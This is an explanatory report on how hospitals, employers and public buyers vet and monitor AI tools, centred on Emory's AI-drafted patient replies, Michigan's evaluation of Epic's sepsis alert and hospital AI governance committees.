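# How schools, employers, hospitals and public buyers check AI systems

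## How organisations that use AI come to check it

In AI governance, an institutional intermediary is an organisation that stands between the maker of an AI system and the people the system affects, and decides whether and how to use it. Hospitals, school districts, employers and public purchasing offices are examples. They approve or refuse tools, write rules for their staff, negotiate contracts and sometimes test what they have bought. Governments require some of this work, but organisations do much of it voluntarily, and some are far more thorough than others.

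A vendor is the company that sells an AI product, often one that runs on a model another company made. A deployer, in EU law, is the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A gatekeeper is a party that can prevent harm by withholding its cooperation, which for a hospital or a school means refusing to buy, approve or allow a tool. A hospital that buys an AI product is normally its deployer, and is also a gatekeeper to the extent that its refusal would keep the product away from patients.

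### A drafted reply, from model to patient

Many American patients write to their doctors through online portals, and the messages arrive in an inbox inside the hospital's electronic health record. Epic, which sells record software to hospitals, announced with Microsoft that generative AI would write first drafts of the replies. The first customers began using the feature in April 2023, and by May 2025 about 374 of Epic's customers were using its generative AI in some form, according to McGunigal's (2025) timeline in *Healthcare Intelligence*.

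OpenAI makes the underlying models, and its terms of use forbid tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", as Bloomberg Government reported in *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. Epic reaches the models through Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft cloud service with its own conditions. An earlier version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* admitted only approved enterprise customers and required "meaningful human oversight" where appropriate. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* rules let it suspend or end a customer's access after severe or repeated abuse. Epic chooses which models its software supports and which hospitals may try a feature early.

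Emory Healthcare, a health system in Georgia, was one of those early hospitals. *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026) describes how it introduced the tool. In July 2024 a team of doctors, nurses and informatics staff began rewriting Epic's standard prompt for primary care, urology and cancer medicine. They removed, for instance, an instruction to answer simply by asking the patient to book an appointment. In August they checked 200 messages. The project reached a "go/no go" decision in September, and Emory switched the tool on.

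The clinician is the last to check an AI-drafted reply to a patient. According to Becker's Hospital Review, in *How Epic, Microsoft plan to use AI to answer patient inquiries*, a doctor may edit the draft or start from a blank message. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians in live pilots used the drafts, and that those who did nearly always had to edit them before sending. Edits are weak evidence of safety, though, since a clinician can fix the tone of a reply and miss a wrong dose. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, points to a growing body of research on how poorly prepared physicians are to take final responsibility for such systems.

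Microsoft can cut off an entire customer, and Epic can withdraw a feature from every hospital. Both know less about the patient than Emory, which can switch the feature off in one department, or a nurse, who can discard a single draft.

### Five levers

Organisations in Emory's position have five main ways to control a tool. The simplest is an approved list, which names the AI tools that staff, pupils or clinicians may use. Emory's nearest equivalent was to open the drafting feature to one department at a time. A list is easy to write, but it only controls the people who follow it. The use of unapproved AI tools is called "shadow AI".

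Conditions of use specify who may use an approved tool, for what, and after what preparation. At Emory, only physicians, advanced practice providers and nurses may use the drafting feature. It appears in their software only after they watch a recorded training session, pass a quiz and attest that they understand the limits of AI. Emory also confines drafts to requests for medical advice. If a message mentions symptoms that need investigation, staff should telephone the patient under its policy.

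A buyer can use a contract to limit what the vendor does with its data, require notice before the model changes, or reserve a right to test. NYU Langone, a New York health system, licensed a private instance of GPT-4 in 2023 so that its doctors could experiment with real patient data and still comply with privacy rules. A public body that writes the same demand into all its purchases is in effect making policy. Contracts can also place duties on the customer. Microsoft's *Code of Conduct* requires customers to obtain the necessary consents and secure their own access, and Microsoft tells them to set up their own usage policies and review processes, which leaves much of the checking to them.

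Local validation means testing a system on the organisation's own data and people, before or during use. Emory's test of 200 messages is a modest example, since Snider gives neither a pass mark nor a count of failures. Even if the reviewers found no dangerous drafts, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases) would allow a true rate of up to 1.5%. Emory receives about 8,000 requests for medical advice a day, so if the tool drafted an answer to each, that rate would mean up to 120 dangerous drafts a day.

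Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) ran a better-designed comparison in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*. Six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing which system had written each reply. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from two systems that the institution managed itself averaged 4.27 (using GPT-4.1) and 4.39 (using Gemini 2.5 Pro), and the clinicians expected to spend less effort editing them. A buyer who relied on the vendor's own account could not have learned this. But the messages were a selected set, and the study did not establish that any of the drafts were clinically safe.

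Monitoring continues after approval, and the Emory case shows why it must. The tool began on GPT-3.5, moved to GPT-4 during the August 2024 tests and then to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 in April 2026. After the move to GPT-5.1, the drafts became wordy, more often invited further discussion, and tended to add guidance on what to do if symptoms got worse. The fix was to add standing instructions to the prompt, including one to leave out precautionary advice about urgent or emergency care unless instructed otherwise. Whether a message should carry such a warning is a clinical question, but it came up during prompt maintenance, nineteen months after the decision to go live.

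Monitoring data also need careful reading. Snider credits AI drafts and automatic routing with cutting the average life of a message from 6.55 days to 2.54 between December 2023 and December 2025. Most of that fall had happened by December 2024, and during that year Emory also centralised its primary care messages and enforced new protocols for prescription renewals. Over the following year, the share of messages completed within 24 hours dropped from 88% to 80%, while message volume rose by about a quarter.

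### Why organisations take the job on

Liability is the most obvious motive. If OpenAI's terms place responsibility on users and Microsoft's place it on customers, the hospital is responsible when a reply harms someone. Professional duty is another motive, because doctors and nurses answer for what they send, whoever drafted it. Data protection law gives hospitals a reason to check even tools that work well. Epic's product lead defended the choice of Azure OpenAI by saying it already complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Some laws put duties directly on organisations that deploy AI, as New York City's does for hiring software.

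Reputation matters most to organisations that have a good one to lose. Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, makes this point about companies that hold personal data, and it readily applies to school districts and hospitals too. Pressure from insurers is still mostly a prospect. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes that insurers, business partners, app stores and cloud platforms require evidence of an AI system's performance as a condition of service, which would make them "de facto verifiers". It does not settle who would oversee them.

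These organisations also know the setting in which the AI is used, which regulators mostly do not. Price (2026) explains in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that the same medical AI can perform differently in two hospitals because patients, staffing and routines differ, and that it can get worse over time even if nobody alters it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authorised more than 1,350 AI-enabled devices by January 2026. Yet among the 903 it had authorised by August 2024, fewer than one in three came with performance figures by sex. Most problem reports to the agency concerned technical faults, but those about human use or workflow were four times as likely to involve harm to a patient. FDA reviewers are badly placed to see how hospital staff use a device. In Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing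 Raises Questions About Safety*, Daniel Herman said of the bedside, "That's not a space the FDA oversees."

Organisations that use AI can also control each use. A regulator typically decides whether a product can enter the market, whereas a hospital can allow the product in urology and forbid it in psychiatry. The law does little to govern individual uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which scores six legal regimes, finds that they cover an AI system's actions only through the deployer's general duties and a requirement for a stop button. There are also few specialist regulators to fill this gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 144 bodies with a role in governing AI, of which nine were dedicated AI regulators.

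### Kraakman's gatekeepers

Legal scholars were asking when to rely on third parties long before AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might have been able to prevent it. The standard cases are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A company that needs an auditor's signature to sell its shares cannot easily defraud investors if the auditor refuses to sign. Hu quotes Kraakman's definition of gatekeepers as those "who are able to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers", and restates the four conditions under which it makes sense to hold them liable:

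- Penalties aimed directly at the wrongdoer do not work, for instance because the authorities cannot find the wrongdoer or because the wrongdoer has nothing to lose.
- Gatekeepers would do too little without a legal duty.
- Gatekeepers can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.
- Gatekeepers can reliably prevent it, even when the wrongdoer goes looking for a laxer one.

AI buyers meet some of these conditions better than others. Vendors and model makers are easy to find and have assets, and Hu notes that direct liability works comparatively well against established organisations. With AI, however, it fails because errors often go unnoticed and nobody brings a case. Private incentives cover only harm that leads to a lawsuit or scandal for the organisation, and a job applicant whom software wrongly screens out may never learn of the error.

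Cost is a serious obstacle for hospitals. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told the Harvard Gazette that, according to people in major hospital systems, properly vetting a complex new algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000 (*AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, 2026). Many hospitals cannot pay that, and those that can may each pay to vet the same product. Price therefore argues in *Distributed Governance of Medical AI* that oversight should take place where the tool is used and that policymakers should help build the capacity for it. Even then, a hospital that refuses a product protects only its own patients, because the vendor can still sell it to other hospitals.

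Gatekeeper theory fits AI buyers least well on incentives. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent, whereas an AI buyer wants the product. Emory handles about 16,500 messages a day and adopted the tool to get through them, so anyone there who found a fault in August 2024 would have had to weigh it against a saving the institution was counting on. There may also be no wrongdoer to stop, since a tool built and sold in good faith can still produce a bad draft.

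### Regulator, intermediary, target

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) offers a broader model from political science. In the usual picture of regulation, a regulator (R) makes rules for a target (T). The model adds an intermediary (I) between them, giving R → I → T. An intermediary is any actor that works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what the target does. The arrangement may be a formal contract, or it may be tacit, as when a regulator writes a disclosure rule expecting campaigners to use the disclosures. Regulators turn to intermediaries for operational capacity (including access to the target), expertise, independence and legitimacy. Intermediaries also find out where a rule is unclear or unworkable and can tell the regulator.

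The main risk in the model is capture, where one party in the system dominates another. The risk is high where the target pays for its own inspection and can choose a lenient inspector, as with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. AI buyers seem less exposed to this than auditors because they pay the vendor rather than being paid by it. But they can still become dependent on the vendor. For example, a hospital that keeps all its records in Epic's software cannot easily switch to another vendor over a disagreement about drafted replies.

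A hospital also has two roles in the model. It is a target of privacy law, and an intermediary when it passes the law's requirements on to its vendors by contract. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that, under article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a new party can take over the original provider's legal duties for a particular system. Abbott and his co-authors allow for such overlaps. Their model fits less well when there is no regulator, because it covers only intermediaries that help carry out someone else's rules. Cohen says that federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI. Emory was largely writing the rule as well as enforcing it when it decided that its drafts should neither diagnose nor prescribe.

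Most proposals to apply the model to AI focus on the companies that rent out computing power. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the case for having these companies keep records and enforce rules, and warns that such a scheme would miss AI models that people download and run on their own machines. Rules set by an employer or a hospital can in principle cover those models too, because they apply to the use of a tool regardless of who hosts it.

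### Four questions and some arithmetic

The protection an organisation's check gives depends on four things. Coverage is the share of actual AI use that goes through the check. Information is what reviewers can learn about a tool from the vendor or their own tests, and it determines how many faults they can find. Authority is their power to refuse a tool or stop its use. Follow-up is monitoring after approval, including another review when the system changes.

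Some invented numbers, which describe no real organisation, show how these combine. Suppose that 60% of AI use goes through review, that review finds half of the serious faults in what it covers, and that the organisation acts on 70% of the findings. The share of serious faults it stops is then

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.21, or 21%.

About four faults in five get through, even though none of the three figures looks disastrous alone. Because the figures are multiplied together, improving the lowest one helps most. Reviewers who found every fault would raise the share of faults stopped to 42%, compared with 35% for full coverage and 30% for perfect authority.

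The 21% estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that faults are as common in reviewed use as in unreviewed use. If staff use unapproved tools for their riskiest tasks, the reviewed 60% of use might contain only 40% of the serious faults, and the organisation would stop only 14% of all serious faults. The estimate also ignores faults that appear after approval. If half of all serious faults arrive later through model updates, and nobody reviews the tool again, the original 21% falls to 10.5%. Emory's drafting tool changed models twice between August 2025 and April 2026.

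## A hospital tests a sepsis alert: the Epic model in Michigan

Reviewers find more faults when they can measure a tool's performance themselves. Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, tested a sepsis alert that Epic sells with its record software. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed the alert by the time the researchers published.

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But no single test confirms sepsis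 while it is developing, so hospitals want software that warns them.

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the software used each patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. It used a form of logistic regression, which gives each input, such as a blood result or a drug order, a fixed weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a risk. A score at or above a threshold triggered an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6.

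### The test and its results

Karandeep Singh, a doctor and data scientist, chaired the committee that oversaw machine learning at Michigan Medicine. The hospital had a licence for the model, which Epic told customers was highly accurate, but nobody had validated it independently, according to a Wired article summarised in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Singh, Andrew Wong and their colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Using criteria close to those of the federal health agencies, they found sepsis in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. Their paper appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021.

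They summarised accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick at random one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the first patient the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(sepsis score > other score) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. Epic's internal documents and other results it had reported put the model's AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The Michigan team measured 0.63.

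The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. Seeing what staff would experience requires choosing a score threshold and counting the patients above and below it. The team reported 6,971 hospitalisations with a score of 6 or more, and 1,709 septic patients who never reached that score before sepsis began. The other figures come from subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
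| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that trigger an alert, here 843 ÷ 2,552, or 33%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12%. There were about seven false alerts for each true one, so even staff who responded only to a patient's first alert would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. (Healthcare Innovation's article gave 15, but the counts support eight, the number Singh also used.) A patient without an alert had a 95% chance of not having sepsis, only slightly higher than the 93% chance for all patients.

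Even these figures overstate the alert's usefulness, because doctors were already treating many of the patients it flagged. Of the 843 septic patients it flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics before sepsis or within three hours of it. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% received timely antibiotics anyway, leaving roughly 680 who did not. In total, about 870 septic patients went without timely antibiotics, and the alert flagged around one in five of them. If the alert was meant to reach those patients, it found one for every 38 alerts.

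### What Epic had measured

Epic built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. It dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh told University of Michigan IHPI that this amounts to predicting the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

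Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later measured how much this mattered at the same hospital, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They took 77,582 hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and varied only which of the model's scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
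| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the septic hospitalisations, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. Michigan Engineering headlined its 2024 article "Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions".

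Some of the fall occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay. At the first relevant order, the median septic patient had 22 orders on file, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that ignored what clinicians ordered. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further, and the extra drop is the evidence that it relied on doctors' behaviour.

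These numbers are easy to misread. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on medical AI, misreports the AUC of 0.87 by saying that the model "reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases". The model's sensitivity in that test was 79%, and that figure used scores from after the patients had become septic.

A customer could hardly have learned this from Epic's own figures. Aquino reported in *CAP Today* that they put the positive predictive value at 16% with a threshold of four. Michigan used a stricter threshold, which would normally make alerts more reliable, yet its figure was 12%, though different rates of sepsis could explain part of the gap. Epic's documents were also confidential. The Michigan researchers said in ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* that "it's hard to know how much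 to trust a model's confidential information sheet" without independent evaluation. No federal regulator had provided one. In their paper, they blamed the model's spread to hundreds of hospitals on "loose federal regulations" and the ease of switching on a model that comes inside the record software.

### Epic's reply

Epic responded within days. Two of its clinicians argued in Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) that predictive models need tuning to each hospital's patients, and said that Epic gave every health system a "validation utility" to check how well the sepsis model worked on its own patients. The company told Fierce Healthcare by email that Michigan's threshold was relatively low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to catch as many possible cases as it could, while a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms for ward doctors and nurses. Epic also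 denied that the model was secret, saying that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs.

The point about the threshold is true, but it is not an adequate defense of the model. Six was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher threshold would have lowered sensitivity below 33%. Changing the threshold also could not have changed the AUC, which covers every possible threshold.

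Epic had a stronger case on openness towards its customers. Singh asked people not to pile on the company, and credited it with letting other developers run their models inside its software. But outsiders cannot check the performance claims if only customers can see the formula, and a hospital that knows the weights still does not know how accurate the model will be on its own patients. TechTarget reported that a spokesperson also said the model was meant to identify harder-to-recognise patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss. The study by Kamran and colleagues tested something close to that claim almost three years later, and the model did no better than chance.

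### Why the same model performs differently elsewhere

Outside evaluations of Epic's original model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The choice of which scores to count, as in Michigan, is one of several causes of that spread.

Patients differ between hospitals. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes research that found the model worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In such hospitals many people without sepsis look as ill as those who have it. A low rate of sepsis creates a different problem. Suppose a hospital's alert has Michigan's 33% sensitivity and gives a false alarm for 17% of patients without sepsis, but only 2% of its patients develop sepsis. The positive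 predictive value is then

(0.33 × 0.02) ÷ (0.33 × 0.02 + 0.17 × 0.98) ≈ 4%

so about 25 patients would need assessment for each case, three times as many as in Michigan.

Including patients who are clearly not very ill raises the AUC. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, where 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. The AUC was 0.89 across all encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom an alert is likely to matter most.

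The model's measured accuracy also depends heavily on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested the same model on the same 198,494 encounters using three standard definitions. The number of septic encounters ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. A vendor and a hospital can therefore honestly report very different AUCs if they define sepsis differently.

Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. One possible explanation is dataset shift, meaning that the patients no longer resembled those whose records Epic had used to build the model. Another is that many patients really were deteriorating and the overstretched staff could not respond even to accurate alerts. Either way, the nurses had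 noticed a problem more than a year before the accuracy study appeared.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed the main criticisms from Michigan. It replaced the fixed weights with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees. Each hospital could now train the model on its own past patients. The new version also defined sepsis using Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that researchers commonly use, instead of billing codes.

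Wong and Singh later studied an updated version of the model with researchers from three other health systems, including Emory. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) examined 227,091 encounters. To make the sites comparable, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value | Septic encounters left out |
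|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the AUCs the vendor reported, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right. The original model, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUC also fell less than the original's, by no more than 0.03 at any site.

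The sites still differ enough that Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its cases if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. The model also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count from the laboratory, so the researchers left out patients who became septic before then. As the last column shows, these made up 30% of septic encounters at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the other 70%, it gave useful warning in about 42% of all septic encounters.

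False alarms remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the hospital, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

These results are also partly circular. The alerts were live during the study, and a patient counted as septic only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which makes a large effect unlikely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model for almost six months in 2024 without showing anyone its scores, before Mass General Brigham considered using it. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of cases, with about nine assessments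 for each one. The original model caught 33% in Michigan with roughly the same workload, though the two groups of patients were different.

### Whether alerts help patients

An alert helps patients only if someone acts on it, however accurate it is. A mediocre one may still do some good if it gets a nurse to the bedside. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that in 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts.

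Epic's main counterexample in 2021 was a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Something other than the system could have caused that reduction. According to a presentation published by the Ohio Hospital Association (2021), most of the favourable evidence on sepsis alerts came from comparisons before and after installation, which are open to the Hawthorne effect, in which staff work differently when they know they are being watched.

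MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to standard care or to standard care plus the Epic alert, which went to pharmacists as well as doctors. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) reported that patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. After five months the team decided it would be unethical to withhold the alert from the other patients. In AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, the implementers credited the way they had organised the response at least as much as the software. The result deserves some caution because one department was judging its own project, and trials that end once the results look good tend to overstate the benefit. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found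 no improvement in time to antibiotics with the same model.

*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US government's health research agency (AHRQ), concluded that recent studies do not support the claim that sepsis prediction tools reduce deaths or time in hospital. A prospective study at several hospitals did link lower mortality to a rival system called TREWS, which Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. Neither of the 2026 evaluations of Epic's second version measured whether patients did better. They show that it ranks patients well, and the MetroHealth trial shows that an alert can speed up treatment when a hospital builds a response around it, but no study has yet shown both for the same version.

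### What the test took, and what followed

To test the model, the Michigan team needed its scores for ten months of patients and a record of what happened to each of them, but not Epic's formula. An editorial published with the 2021 paper warned that more complex models might present "insurmountable barriers" to local testing. The evaluations of the second version suggest otherwise, since a hospital can compare stored scores with outcomes however the software produced them. It does need people who can define an outcome, extract it from messy records and discard predictions that came too late to be useful. The editorial urged health systems to employ data scientists for this work, as they already pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines. Michigan had such staff because it is a research university, but many hospitals do not. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install these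 tools without any internal validation.

The team was also free to publish. If Michigan had not published the result, other customers would have kept relying on Epic's information sheet, and the company would have had less reason to rebuild the model.

But the paper appeared three years after Epic released the model, when 170 customers were already using it. The researchers had no power over the other customers and little over their own hospital. Michigan used the original model to trigger alerts until it switched to the second version in November 2024, more than three years after the paper appeared. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the original.

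## Hospital AI committees in the United States and the end of federal model cards

Few American hospitals employ people who can test a vendor's model against the hospital's own records, as Michigan's researchers did with the sepsis alert. Most hospitals that use AI rely on a committee, which asks the vendor for evidence, decides whether that evidence is good enough and tries to keep track of the tool afterwards. Federal rules require companies that sell certified record software to supply much of this evidence in a model card, a structured statement of what a model is for, how the vendor built it and how well it performs. The requirement took effect in January 2025 and ends on December 28, 2026.

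### A small hospital's committee

North Country Hospital in Newport, Vermont, is a critical access hospital, a federal category for small and mostly remote hospitals. In early 2025 it was considering an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Its doctors already asked patients to consent to a human scribe and wanted to know whether that consent covered software that would store recordings on a vendor's servers. The hospital's ethics committee recommended that staff tell patients about the software and ask for their consent. It also recommended a permanent AI group, because AI was appearing in other departments too.

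*AI Governance Is No Longer Optional* (Batchelder and Dale, 2026) describes how the resulting committee works. Anyone who wants a tool fills in a request form that covers the vendor, the expected benefit, the risks, the patient data involved, the cost and the "business owner", who is accountable for the tool. The committee classifies the request and sends the vendor a questionnaire about validation, bias testing, security, maintenance and how the company prevents drift, the loss of accuracy as patients and clinical practice change. The committee's members include clinicians, IT staff, managers, compliance staff and ethicists. Some had hardly used AI before they joined, and Batchelder and Dale value them for asking basic questions about what could go wrong.

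The committee can recommend approval, conditional approval or deferral, but not refusal. A long deferral may have the same effect, but it lets the committee avoid telling a colleague or a vendor that a tool is not good enough.

Before a tool goes live, the hospital checks that staff have finished their training and that the data are secure. The committee re-evaluates each tool every year and after major upgrades. Between reviews, the committee relies on the business owner to report results, and a manager who asked for a tool has some reason to present it as a success.

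Administrative tools that play no part in diagnosis or treatment go through a faster review. That is sensible for a hospital with no data scientists, but a tool that looks administrative can still affect patients. For example, if a clinic double-books the appointments that software predicts patients will miss, those patients may wait longer to see a doctor.

Much of North Country's AI comes as features that vendors add to software the hospital already runs, so nobody fills in a form for it. The committee therefore also has to find out which existing systems contain AI and where staff see its output.

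Batchelder and Dale's account shows that a hospital with few resources can set up an orderly process. It is weaker evidence that the process catches faults, because it gives no count of requests, deferrals or problems found after launch. Dale co-chairs the committee, and Batchelder runs the consultancy that sponsored the article.

### Committees in large hospital groups

CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, gives its committee more power. The committee's 25 members come from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and the organisation's religious mission. It has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, according to *Avoiding Missteps*, the American Hospital Association's account of one of its conference sessions. Daniel Barchi, CommonSpirit's chief information officer, said the response was "You're out" when the vendor of its ambient scribe could not meet its requirements on the use of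 patient data during contract renegotiations.

CommonSpirit could say this because the vendor needed its signature to renew the contract and had a lot to lose if 150 hospitals left. But the dispute was about data terms, which a lawyer can check by reading the contract. To check whether an AI scribe omits or invents symptoms, a hospital has to compare the scribe's notes with what patients and doctors said.

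The 17 rejections are hard to interpret. CommonSpirit has 260 active AI tools. If each had come from one proposal, the committee would have rejected about 6% of proposals (17 ÷ 277). But proposals and tools may not match one to one, and the count of rejections leaves out proposals that the committee approved only after changes and ideas that staff dropped because they expected a refusal. A low rejection rate could mean that the committee is lenient or that people bring it better proposals.

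The dashboard that tracks those tools also shows that 120 people died in North American hospital parking lots and garages in the previous year. Barchi uses this figure to argue that AI is one risk among many. The comparison would be more informative if hospitals also counted patients harmed by AI tools, but that is much harder.

Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, has no separate AI committee. It has written responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee, and teams in each area aim to decide on an idea within 30 days. Intermountain's chief executive, Rob Allen, told the same session about an error that came to light in use, of a kind that a reviewer reading a vendor's questionnaire could miss. A nurse had noted that housekeeping was turning over a room, and an AI summary of the record said that the care team had "cleaned the patient".

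Reading the output catches such errors, but it takes time. WellSpan Health, which has nine hospitals, uses an AI assistant that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month, and AHA reports that a person reviews every interaction. If each review took two minutes, the reviews would take about 4,700 hours a month, or roughly 29 full-time staff. WellSpan presents full review as a stage before it gives the assistant more autonomy, and the staff time required gives it a strong reason to move to the next stage.

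### Guidance from the Joint Commission

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It wrote the guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven parts: governance and policies, patient privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety incidents, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. North Country's process addresses most of these at least in part.

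The part on incidents covers more than a single committee can do alone, because a shared, anonymous reporting system could warn other hospitals that use the same product.

The two bodies made the guidance voluntary and kept it separate from the accreditation standards, so a hospital could ignore it without risking its accreditation. An accreditation standard would have much more force, because many hospitals rely on accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments. The two bodies said that practical playbooks and an optional certification would follow.

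### How many hospitals check their models

The best national figures come from a yearly American Hospital Association survey, partly funded by the federal health department. The survey asks about predictive AI, meaning models that classify people or give them a risk score, so it does not cover ambient scribes. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used such models in their record software in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The next table covers only the hospitals that used these models.

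| Share of hospitals using predictive AI that | 2023, at least a few models | 2023, all or most models | 2024, at least a few models | 2024, all or most models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evaluated accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| evaluated bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| monitored or evaluated after launch | not asked | not asked | 79% | 58% |

An earlier analysis by Nong and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on local data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. It used the 2023 survey, and Chang and colleagues report higher figures for that same year, 80% and 73%. The gap between Nong and colleagues' figures and the 2024 figures of 82% and 74% is therefore not reliable evidence of progress in one year.

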